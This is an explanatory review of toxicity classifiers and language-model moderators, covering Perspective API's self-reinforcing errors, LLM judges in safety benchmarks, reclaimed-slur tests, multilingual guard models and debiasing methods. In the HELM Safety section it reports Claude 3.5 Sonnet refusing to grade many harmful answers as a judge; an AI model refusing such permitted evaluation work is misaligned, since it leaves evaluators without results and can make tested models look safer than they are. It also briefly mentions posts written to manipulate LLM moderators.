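In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective's errors became harder to notice because researchers used it to label datasets, filter training data and evaluate the resulting models. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless writing about gay people, a filter removes that writing and the model learns to produce less of it. The benchmark then rates the model as less toxic for avoiding the subject.

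The two-model example shows how large this effect could be. If Model B stopped writing about gay people and its false positive rate fell from 6% to 1%, its measured toxicity would fall from 7.5% to 2.6%, even though it would write just as many toxic sentences. If it stopped writing anything toxic but still wrote about gay people, its measured toxicity would fall to 6%. A developer who cared only about the benchmark would therefore prefer the first change, which lowers the score by more than three times as much.

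Direct evidence supports several parts of the argument. Scorers over-flag certain harmless text, and filtering with them can make a model worse at predicting that text. Lu and colleagues used Perspective scores both to train Quark and to test it. Welbl and colleagues filtered training data with Perspective partly because they would also use it for evaluation, but they filtered outputs with a separate classifier so that the same tool wouldn't both filter and score them.

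The claim that these steps amplify one another across the field is an inference. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that it rests on "convergent qualitative evidence" and their literature search. None of these studies traced a particular error from the filter into a model and then into the model's benchmark result, or compared that result with an independent judge's.

Welbl and colleagues' results support the argument only in part. Perspective rated their filtered model's output as much less toxic, but people also rated it as less toxic, so the improvement wasn't just an artefact of using the same tool to filter and evaluate. The filter also didn't hide every error. Perspective still flagged the filtered model's sentences about gay people, and these flags led the researchers to the problem. Using one tool throughout hides an error only to the extent that the model stops producing the text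 that would reveal it.

A different judge helps only if it makes different mistakes, which Detoxify, trained on Jigsaw's labels, may not.

### The judges that replaced Perspective

Some benchmarks kept using Perspective until recently. *aiXamine* still used it in April 2025 to judge continuations of toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Others had already switched to general language models instructed to act as judges.

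The HELM project made this change in a new suite, which Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe in *HELM Safety*. The suite leaves out *RealToxicityPrompts*. Its five tests cover social bias, compliance with harmful requests and unnecessary refusals. One test is multiple-choice, and the other four are scored by averaging ratings from GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

A language model used as a judge may refuse to grade harmful text. Kaiyom and colleagues tried four judges on a set of answers that had caused many failures. GPT-4o graded all of them, and Llama 3.1 405B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro graded 99.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 72.8%, and it tended to refuse the more harmful ones. Dropping the ungraded answers from a benchmark would make the tested model look safer than it was.

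Scores on one test in the suite, built from people's attempts to provoke harmful replies, are now so high that small errors by the judges could change the order of the models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reports that six leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on this test, where 1 is the safest. Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, a page with results for 81 models on the same test, describes it as saturated. A judge that wrongly marked down 2% of one model's safe answers could move that model below another. On HarmBench, a harder test in the suite, scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98, so errors of that size would matter much less.

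Newer benchmarks have made similar choices:

- *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), which covers low-resource languages used in Singapore, has GPT-4o mini label each reply as hateful or not.
- *IndicSafe* (2026) has GPT-4o sort about 60,000 outputs in 12 South Asian languages into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous.
- *TriEval* (2026) replaces Perspective with a language model because Perspective's scores can change between versions.

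Using a language model as the judge solves the problem that *TriEval* identifies only if the benchmark's users all use the same model version and instructions, because companies update hosted language models too.

Benchmark developers often check a judge by measuring how well it agrees with people. *IndicSafe* reports a Cohen's kappa of about 0.64 on the 5% of outputs that people checked. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It treats all disagreements alike, so a kappa for the whole sample doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes fall mainly on one kind of text.

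Some studies have tested how judges treat dialects. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) used programs and machine translation to turn statements from ToxiGen into 60 language varieties, then had three fairly small language models rate the statements' toxicity. The models matched the human ratings only about 49% of the time, but they were usually about as accurate on a dialect as on the standard variety, with an average difference of about 4 percentage points.

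Similar accuracy doesn't rule out bias, however. Suppose half the statements in a set are toxic. A judge that flagged every statement in a dialect and none in the standard variety would be right half the time on both. By the study's measure it would be perfectly consistent, yet it would wrongly flag every harmless statement in the dialect. The translated statements may also differ from how people write in these varieties.

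*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found a bias that a measure of overall agreement with human raters would miss. Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic language model, label 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had already rated. Among comments that most raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with four or more such words. Individual human raters, each compared with the other raters of the same comment, flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

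All seven language models in the study over-flagged comments that address other people. This error can create a false finding about how toxicity changes as a thread gets deeper. Deeper replies address other people more often, so toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points according to the human labels. Applying the standard correction with a single pair of error rates for all comments made the false rise more than twice as steep, at 2.02 points per level.

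Haiku didn't over-flag "you" in a collection of dialogues between people and chatbots, so these results don't transfer directly to chatbot benchmarks. But they show that an agreement figure can guarantee little. Yue and Vance proved that a judge could flag the right number of comments, reach a kappa of 0.9 and still produce anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. *IndicSafe*'s kappa of 0.64 leaves even more room for errors concentrated on one group or dialect. To find such errors, people would have to label harmless outputs from each group separately and count how many the judge flags.

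## Do moderators built on large language models make the same errors?

Moderators built on large language models mostly make the same errors. Unlike Perspective, a language model can read a policy and take account of who is speaking, but in tests published in 2026, language models still flagged a lot of harmless text that contained slurs, jokes or quotations. Larger guard models were better than a small one at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones in nine languages, but not in Arabic or in Hindi written in Latin letters.

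### How a language model applies a written policy

Changing Perspective's definition of toxicity would mean collecting new labels and retraining the model. With a language model, a developer can write the rules into the prompt and change them by editing a sentence. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes this approach, in which the prompt may also include examples of texts that do and don't break the rules.

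The prompt joins an instruction, the policy and the text to be judged. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the developer sets a threshold. ShieldGemma, for example, answers whether a text violates the policy. If its internal values for "Yes" and "No" are *a* and *b*, the probability of a violation is

*e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ)

With a threshold of 0.5, ShieldGemma flags the text when *a* is larger than *b*. If *a* exceeds *b* by 0.5, the probability is 0.62. If adding a sentence to the policy then lowers *a* by 1, the probability falls to 0.38 and ShieldGemma no longer flags the text.

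A written policy could prevent some familiar errors, for example by stating that a slur used in solidarity is allowed. A classifier would have to learn that exception from examples. The prompt can also describe the post's author, as in the template from *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), which includes fields for the account's name, biography and country. Dorn and colleagues had already found that LLaMA 2 wrongly flagged far fewer posts when the prompt gave the author's group and examples with explanations.

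A moderation policy leaves a lot to the model's interpretation. Llama Guard 3 prohibits text that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". A friendly use of a reclaimed slur doesn't fit that description, but the policy doesn't mention the case. ShieldGemma's policy prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a group, so a reclaimed racial slur could fall under either rule. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) adds that people can write posts designed to manipulate the model, and argues that a policy in a prompt is not reliable enough by itself.

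### A test on 300 posts with slurs

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang tested how well moderators built on large language models recognise reclaimed slurs. They used 100 posts for each of three words: the n-word, the f-word (an anti-gay slur) and the b-word ("bitch"). The posts and labels come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, for which Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited six to nine members of the relevant community to label the posts for each word. Chance and Chang used the majority label to class each use as reclaimed or derogatory, and about 59% were reclaimed.

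They compared Perspective with four moderation systems (OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and one they call WildChat). Their main measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

kappa = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of posts on which the system and the community agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. The community called 41% of posts derogatory and 59% reclaimed. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, and agreed with the community on 37% of posts, so it called about 96% of posts derogatory (59% + 37%). Chance agreement would be 0.96 × 0.41 + 0.04 × 0.59, or about 0.42, which gives a kappa of about −0.08.

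For the three slurs combined, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where almost every system scored below zero and the best reached 0.04. The moderation systems were not consistently better or worse than the general models, and Perspective scored near the bottom.

The community members also disagreed about the n-word, so the low scores for it don't necessarily mean that the systems understand it worst. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues measured the members' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can compare more than two people and, like kappa, is 0 at chance level. For whether a use was reclaimed, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. Six other people might have produced quite different majority labels for the n-word, and no system could reliably match such labels.

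The comparison with Perspective is better evidence of a problem with the n-word. Perspective gave every post containing the word a score of at least 0.40 for "identity attack", in effect treating the posts as if their authors were not Black. On average, its scores differed by 0.14 from the share of annotators who would want the post reported if its author were not Black, and by 0.42 from the share who would want it reported if the author were Black.

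Chance and Chang also had to convert the models' different outputs into the same two labels. They counted "unsafe" from Llama Guard 3 as "derogatory", although a post can be unsafe for other reasons. This probably made little difference, because nearly all of that model's flags were for hate. The conversion matters more for WildGuard, which was built mainly to judge requests to a chatbot. It makes little sense to ask whether a social media post is a harmful request, so WildGuard's result is weak evidence of how well it performs its intended task.

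The results for OpenAI's endpoint shouldn't count as evidence about it, because the labels and explanations probably came from a chat model. Chance and Chang treat the endpoint as a text generator that returned a label and an explanation, but OpenAI documents only flags and category scores. According to a separate OpenAI guide, developers can request moderation scores alongside a chat model's reply, and the chat model "still generates normally". This would also explain why the labels and explanations closely resembled GPT-4o's.

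The endpoint's category scores don't have this problem. Many reclaimed posts received higher scores for hate or harassment than the share of annotators who called them derogatory, while many derogatory posts with the b-word scored near zero. The endpoint therefore seems to make both kinds of error on these posts.

### What happened when the prompt defined reclamation

Chance and Chang repeated the test with added definitions. They specified in ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, and the model's F1 for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

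A system that called every post reclaimed, and so never flagged anything, would do better than this, even though the improvement sounds large. Its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.59, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.59 / 1.59, or 0.74.

ShieldGemma improved mainly because it became more lenient. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. For the b-word, the score fell slightly more for derogatory posts. Most of the overall difference between the two drops therefore probably came from the f-word. For the other two words, the new sentence worked much like a higher threshold, which reduces false positives but lets more abuse through.

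Definitions also helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2, but they made Llama 3.1 and WildChat worse. With the definitions, the models' explanations converged on the same few words. Terms from the definition of "reclaimed" appeared even when a model had classified a post as derogatory. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change models' explanations more than the way they reach a classification.

The test can't show how much the definitions contributed, because the longer prompt also added an instruction for the general models to assume that the author belonged to the group. The community members had made the same assumption when labelling the posts, so GPT-4o may have improved because its labels now rested on the same assumption as theirs. A third prompt, with the assumption but no definitions, would have separated the two effects.

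Chance and Chang also conclude that Llama Guard 3 can't be steered, but they tested it only with its standard policy, which users can rewrite.

### Newer general models

The general models in that test date from 2024 or earlier. Three other studies from 2026 tested newer models, and none found that false positives had gone away.

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human labels on about 7,800 machine-written texts about identity groups. GPT-5-mini labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful (about 18% of the harmless texts) and 270 hateful texts as harmless (about 7% of the hateful texts). Its F1 score of 0.865 was almost identical to that of the best older detector. It found more of the hateful texts than that detector did, but a smaller share of the texts it flagged were actually hateful (82%, compared with 89%).

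Its F1 also varied by group, from 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for texts about Black people to 0.96 for texts about Christians. This gap is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure over-flagging, because F1 also depends on how much hate the moderator misses and how common hate is in the texts about each group.

*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested whether models follow the rule they are given. One rule covered offensive wording but excused mild, joking or quoted words unless they were severe, repeated or dominant. Another covered hostile intent and excused quotation, criticism and reporting. The table shows results on the Civil Comments dataset.

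| Model and rule | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, offensive wording | 63% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2, hostile intent | 91% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, offensive wording | 57% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hostile intent | 92% | 25% |

The models caught nearly all violations of the wording rule but also flagged many comments that the rule exempted. They missed most violations of the intent rule, but their accuracy on it was still high because few comments broke it.

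The labels behind these figures depend on another language model, GPT-4.1, which scored each text on six features, such as offensive vocabulary and neutrality. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels. Five people checked 200 examples, and their majority view matched the labels for 82% under the wording rule and 84% under the intent rule. Some of the apparent false positives are therefore probably labelling errors, though the overall pattern stayed the same when the researchers varied the formulas' cut-offs.

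Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, ran the most realistic test. They used representative samples of tweets posted on one day in 2022, labeled by trained native speakers of eight languages. They gave GPT-5.1 a definition of hate speech and told it not to flag posts that were merely offensive, political or profane. It caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but most of what it flagged was not hateful.

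The precision is low partly because only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. At that rate, even a moderator that caught 90% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would have a precision of only 21%. A developer who used it to filter data would discard about four harmless texts for each hateful one.

None of the three studies compares dialects or measures false positives separately for each identity group, so they can't show whether newer models over-flag African American English less than Perspective does. Such tests are uncommon. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies of hate speech detection, only 36% of which fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. The models have also changed since these studies, and OpenAI's guide now uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its examples.

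### Guard models in eleven languages

Tests of open guard models show more clearly what extra capability can achieve. Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems on *HateCheck* and its multilingual version: a word list, a multilingual toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard and the guard model PolyGuard. They measured how well each system distinguished hate expressed without slurs, swearing or explicit insults from harmless text that resembles hate, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it.

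The measure for systems that return a score was AUC, the chance that a hateful sentence scores above a harmless one. The measure for native speakers, who had labelled the same sentences one at a time, was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hateful sentences and the share of harmless sentences that a person labels correctly. The two measures are equal when a system gives only yes-or-no answers, and chance level is 0.5 on both. The table shows the guard models' results in six of the eleven languages.

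| Language | Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | PolyGuard, 7 billion | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| German | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers called 55% of the sentences meant to be harmless hateful. The French results therefore reflect disputed labels more than good performance. The English standard may be too high because *HateCheck* includes only sentences on which most annotators agreed with the intended label.

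Both larger guard models averaged 0.81 across the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi, compared with 0.65 for the small one. In Arabic and Hindi they were barely better than chance, although PolyGuard's training data covers both languages. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard missed 63% of the hateful sentences in Arabic and 77% in Hindi, but only 9% in English.

A higher AUC didn't always mean fewer false positives. PolyGuard had the highest AUC in English, but at its default threshold it flagged 61% of the harmless English sentences, compared with 26% for the larger Qwen3Guard. The average of the false positive and false negative rates was 31% for PolyGuard and 17% for Qwen3Guard. But PolyGuard missed fewer than 1% of the hateful sentences, so it might do much better with a higher threshold.

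There was also modest progress on reclaimed slurs. The small Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 52% of *HateCheck*'s harmless sentences containing them, compared with about 60% to 82% for the four systems in the original 2021 test.

All three guard models were built to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, so this test was outside their intended task. The test sentences are also short and artificial. They have been public for years, so some may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the results.

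The three researchers have a commercial interest in the subject. One founded Tuteliq, a company that detects harmful behaviour in online conversations, another co-founded it, and the third advises it. They didn't test its product. They ran open models on public data and released their code, so others can check the measurements. Their commercial interest is more of a concern for the argument they base on those measurements.

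### Do over-flagging and missed harm have the same cause?

Sabadin and colleagues argue that moderators built on large language models make the same errors. They say scorers judge a message by its words and style rather than by what it does. Such a scorer flags a slur used in a friendly way because it looks like abuse, and passes a polite threat because it doesn't. It can therefore flag a community's ordinary speech and also miss abuse aimed at that community.

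Their clearest example is the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could be part of grooming if an adult stranger sends it to a 13-year-old, but is harmless if an older sibling sends it while planning a surprise present. A list of bad words could not distinguish the two cases. Coded hate creates a similar problem. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* describes a video celebrating the Holocaust in which a juice box emoji stood for Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews".

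The word list and the older classifier fit the argument fairly well. In languages where they flagged more harmless text, they missed less hate (correlations of −0.91 for the word list and −0.73 for the classifier). How much text they flagged depended on how many words the list contained for that language and how high the classifier's scores ran in it. Neither could tell hateful sentences from harmless ones much better than chance, so they caught more hate mostly by flagging more text of both kinds.

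The evidence that a single language can have high rates of both errors is weaker. It comes from PolyGuard, which flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic sentences, its highest rate in any language, and missed 16% of the hateful ones, its second-highest rate. But the rate at which it flagged harmless sentences varied between languages no more than chance would produce. Hindi also doesn't fit the pattern, since PolyGuard missed hateful sentences most often there but flagged harmless ones least often.

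Low scores also don't show why a system failed. A model may do badly in Arabic because its Arabic is poor, even if it judges messages by what they do. Some false positives also have causes outside this account, such as mislabelled training data or a policy that prohibits certain words whatever the intent. And a system that judges what messages do would need information about who is speaking, which could mean reading more of people's private conversations.

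The researchers hypothesise that judging behaviour has an advantage, but they haven't tested such a system, and suitable tests for grooming, coercion and scams don't yet exist. Whether or not the hypothesis is right, they advise anyone who reduces false positives for a group to check whether the system now misses more abuse aimed at that group. With ShieldGemma, for example, the sentence that protected reclaimed slurs also lowered the scores for derogatory ones.

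## Which repairs to the scorer have worked?

Several repairs have made scorers less likely to flag harmless text that names a group, usually with a small measured loss of accuracy. Bias against African American English (AAE) has been harder to reduce. The larger reductions came from correcting labels or from adding correctly labeled dialect text. Few studies report how much more abuse a repaired scorer misses.

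### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues repaired their Wikipedia scorer by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to its training data. For each of the most affected identity terms, they added enough harmless text to lower the share of toxic examples to that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for texts of different lengths. Raters checked 1,000 of the passages and judged 99.5% of them harmless.

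The additions enlarged the training data by less than 4%. On the template sentences, the sum of the differences in false positive rate between identity terms fell by 29%, while adding the same amount of random article text raised it by 5%. The differences in missed toxicity shrank by 16%. On ordinary comments, the AUC barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. However, the bias measurements covered only template sentences.

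Reichert and colleagues tested a similar repair on real comments, with worse results. They wrote templates, had a program paraphrase them, and resampled the data so that half the comments were toxic and half of each kind contained identity terms. Before the change, their simplest model wrongly flagged 3% of comments that mentioned an identity and 1% of the others. Afterwards it wrongly flagged 10% and 6%. The ratio between the two rates fell from 3 to 1.7, but both rates rose, probably because rebalancing increased the toxic share of the training data from about 8% to 50%, which pushes every score up. A higher threshold for flagging comments might have prevented some of these errors.

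*ToxiGen* (2022) used a language model to write more than 274,000 sentences about 13 minority groups, with roughly equal numbers of toxic and harmless sentences for each group. Some of these sentences came from a procedure that searches for sentences a toxicity classifier gets wrong. Further training on ToxiGen improved existing hate speech classifiers on three human-written datasets.

But a scorer can perform better overall without producing fewer false positives for a particular group. The version of HateBERT trained on ToxiGen flagged nearly a third of the harmless queer slang that Veloso and colleagues collected. Newer models can also fail on ToxiGen's own sentences. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as moderators, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but not Gemma 2, flagged a sentence that describes coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing.

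### Swapping identity terms

A scorer that ignores identity should give "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same score. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, compared three ways to train for this. "Blindness" replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. Augmentation adds copies of the training sentences with the terms swapped and the labels unchanged. "Logit pairing" adds a penalty for treating a sentence *x* and its swapped version *x′* differently:

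ordinary penalty + *λ* × average of |*g(x)* − *g(x′)*|

Here *g* is the classifier's output before conversion to a probability, and *λ* sets the strength. Blindness and logit pairing reduced the differences without making the classifier less accurate.

Swapping identity terms assumes that the new sentence makes sense and should keep the original label. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, found that this assumption often fails. One of their methods turned "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina". Others broke the Dutch rule that an adjective's ending must match its noun.

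They nevertheless used the swapped posts to train a Dutch language model to sort posts as acceptable, inappropriate, offensive or violent. The model misclassified between 16% and 19% of acceptable posts, depending on the swapping method, down from 28%. But it failed to recognise about 20% of offensive posts as offensive, up from 9%. Overall accuracy rose from 75% to between 77% and 79%, which doesn't reflect the increase in missed offensive posts. None of the versions added an equal amount of unswapped text, so it's also unclear how much of the change came from the swapping.

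### Changing what the classifier relies on

Deleting identity terms would stop a scorer from reacting to them, but it would also hide who a hateful sentence attacks. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tried to make a classifier rely on the surrounding words instead. They estimated a word's importance, *φ(w)*, by masking it and measuring how far the hate score fell, averaged over many versions of the neighbouring words. Training then minimised

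ordinary penalty + *α* × Σ *φ(w)*²

where the sum covers the identity terms in the text. The classifier can still use such a term in combination with other words, but it pays a price if the term raises the score by itself.

They trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and tested it on other Gab posts and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained at least one of 25 identity terms. They assumed the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations.

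| Version | Articles wrongly flagged | Precision on Gab | Recall on Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 22.2% | 69.9% | 66.8% |
| Identity terms deleted | 10.2% | 67.6% | 60.1% |
| Mild penalty (*α* = 0.1) | 16.8% | 70.2% | 69.0% |
| Strong penalty (*α* = 1) | 9.9% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

The strong penalty cut false positives on news articles by more than half without missing more hate on Gab. Deleting the terms worked as well on the articles but missed more hate. But the strong penalty also raised false positives on Gab from about 107 to 143, an estimate based on precision, recall and the test set's 372 hateful and 1,214 harmless posts. The mild penalty left false positives on Gab almost unchanged. Recall varied by several points between training runs, so its small rises may be due to chance.

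Dialect has no short list of words to penalise. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to hide it from the classifier altogether. Their system has three parts: an encoder that turns a tweet into numbers, a classifier that uses those numbers to predict abuse, and an "adversary" that uses them to guess whether the tweet is in AAE. The adversary trains to guess correctly. The encoder and classifier then train to minimise

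*α* × (error in predicting abuse) + (1 − *α*) × (penalty when the adversary's guess differs from 0.5)

A guess of 0.5 means that the adversary can't tell. The two steps alternate, with *α* at 0.05.

When they trained on the larger of the two crowd-labelled Twitter collections from the 2019 studies, the false positive rate for abuse on AAE tweets fell from 20.9% to 17.7%. On AAE tweets from the Blodgett collection, which they assumed were harmless, it fell from 16.4% to 14.3%. Accuracy on the labelled tweets fell from 81.2% to 80.3%.

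The method failed on the smaller collection, where false positives on AAE tweets rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. That rise is about two tweets, because raters had labelled 97% of the AAE test tweets toxic, leaving only 49 harmless ones. But the rate on the Blodgett tweets didn't improve either.

Even the better result is hard to interpret because the researchers didn't report false positives for other tweets. The classifier may have become more lenient towards everyone. The adversary could also still detect much of the dialect, as its accuracy fell by at most 10 points. Removing more of the dialect information eventually made the classifier much worse at detecting abuse.

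### Relabelling AAE tweets

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared several automated repairs with correcting the labels. They used about 86,000 tweets from the same larger collection and trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

One repair, debiased training, pairs the main classifier with a crude one whose only input is the suspected source of bias, such as the probability that a tweet is in AAE. Researchers train the two together, so learning a pattern the crude classifier already captures does less to lower their combined error. They then discard the crude classifier.

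Other repairs remove two-thirds of the training tweets. AFLite drops tweets that simple classifiers label correctly, on the theory that such tweets can be labeled using shortcuts. DataMaps tracks the classifier's confidence in each tweet's label during training. The researchers used it to keep only the hardest third, where confidence stayed low.

The relabelling method was based on the assumption that a tweet in African American English (AAE) and its translation into White-aligned English deserve the same label. The idea came partly from the earlier finding that raters who knew a tweet's dialect called fewer AAE tweets offensive. GPT-3 translated the AAE tweets after being given four example translations. If a classifier rated the translation of a "toxic" tweet as harmless, the original's label was changed. One such tweet said "don't be mad if I forget about yo ass", which GPT-3 translated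 as "don't be mad if I forget about you". The method changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets.

The table shows false positive rates for AAE, then the share of all tweets that were flagged in a separate sample whose authors had stated their race.

| Training | Harmless AAE flagged | Black authors | White authors | Ratio | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 | 92.3 |
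| Debiased for dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.67 | 92.3 |
| Random third of tweets | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 1.60 | 92.2 |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 1.59 | 91.9 |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 | 92.6 |
| Relabelled | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 | 91.6 |

Relabelling tweets gave the lowest false positive rate and the lowest ratio of flagging rates between Black and white authors. Debiased training hardly helped, and filtering the training data with AFLite did no better than deleting tweets at random. Training on only the hardest third of the data reduced false positives for African American English but increased the ratio between Black and white authors.

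The drop in F1 from 92.3 to 91.6 may overstate how much relabelling hurt the classifier, because the test tweets kept their old labels and a less biased classifier will disagree with some of them. But some new labels were wrong. The researchers checked 50 and agreed with 84% on average. If that holds for all 954, about 150 toxic tweets were wrongly relabelled as harmless. Translation can also remove more than dialect. GPT-3 replaced a form of the n-word with "guy", and dropping "ass" removes a swear word. The researchers warn against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen few varieties of AAE, and recommend recruiting AAE speakers to label tweets instead.

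*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) suggests that dialect bias is much easier to repair when the labels are right from the start. The paper tested filters that check a user's request before an image generator draws it. One open filter flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard English, 32.4% in AAE and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. Random typos that changed the text by a comparable amount had almost no effect, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the filter's behavior.

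They then retrained a small classifier on different mixes of dialects, keeping the total number of requests the same. When the training data was all standard English, the false positive rate for the other dialects differed from the standard English rate by 11.5 percentage points on average. The difference fell to 0.1 points when 1% of the data was in other dialects, and it disappeared with equal shares. The classifier detected harmful requests almost equally well across dialects in every mix.

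GPT-5.4 translated every request from standard English, and the dialect versions kept the original labels, so no rater could misjudge them. But the test requests were translated the same way, and the repaired classifier got nearly all of them right, which suggests the test was easy. Harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, so the classifier may have learned to tell the collections apart. The result supports collecting correctly labelled dialect text but doesn't show that 1% would be enough for real posts.

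### Choosing whose labels to learn

Raters from the affected group can supply better labels, but the benefit depends on the test. Goyal and colleagues compared models trained on three groups' ratings of the same comments. On *HateCheck*, the AUC was 0.792 with LGBTQ raters, 0.746 with the control group and 0.709 with African American raters. On Civil Comments, the order reversed, with 0.869 for LGBTQ raters, 0.903 for the control group and 0.914 for African American raters. Ordinary crowd workers had labelled the Civil Comments test set, so the model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels may have scored lower because it disagreed with those workers rather than because it made mistakes.

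*Jury Learning* (2022) predicts how each individual annotator would rate a comment and lets the person running the scorer choose the mix of annotators on the "jury", so no single group has to be chosen in advance. Suppose the model predicts that 20% of a slur's target group and 60% of other people would call a post toxic. The predicted share of toxic ratings would be 56% for a jury with one group member in ten and 40% for a jury with equal numbers. With a threshold of 50%, only the first jury would lead the scorer to flag the post.

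The method predicted individual annotators' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that learns one combined label. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. The choice of jury therefore matters, but this result doesn't show that the new classifications contained fewer false positives.

Giving each person a separate threshold requires no retraining. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that this raised Perspective's accuracy from 0.37 to 0.68 at predicting what people wanted removed. However, a scorer that flagged nothing would have been right about 66% of the time, because people objected to only about a third of the comments. The reported precision and accuracy imply that the shared threshold flagged nearly everything, which explains the low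 starting accuracy. Separate thresholds for LGBTQ+ people or for racial groups brought no improvement. Changing a threshold makes a scorer stricter or more lenient about everything, so it can't help when a harmless greeting scores above a real insult.

### Repairing guard models and closed services

Users of a closed service can't retrain it, but they can train a small model to correct its scores. Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, built one with roughly a thousand parameters that learns to combine the various scores from three scorers, including Detoxify. They trained a first version, found the groups whose safe texts scored too high or whose unsafe texts scored too low, and retrained with more examples from those groups. They also added versions of each text that named other groups.

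For hate, the variance of the scores across versions of the same text fell by 66%, so the typical spread fell by about 42%. Scoring also improved for harmful requests, such as one for a letter threatening Latinos, whose score rose from 0.11 to 0.94. The score for a request for advice for someone coming out as gay fell from 0.50 to 0.02. On the original test set, a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds fell by 1.8%.

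Language models helped write the training and test texts, so the gain on real requests may be smaller. The correcting model also takes only scores as input, so it can't separate a harmless text from an abusive one if each of the three scorers gives both the same score.

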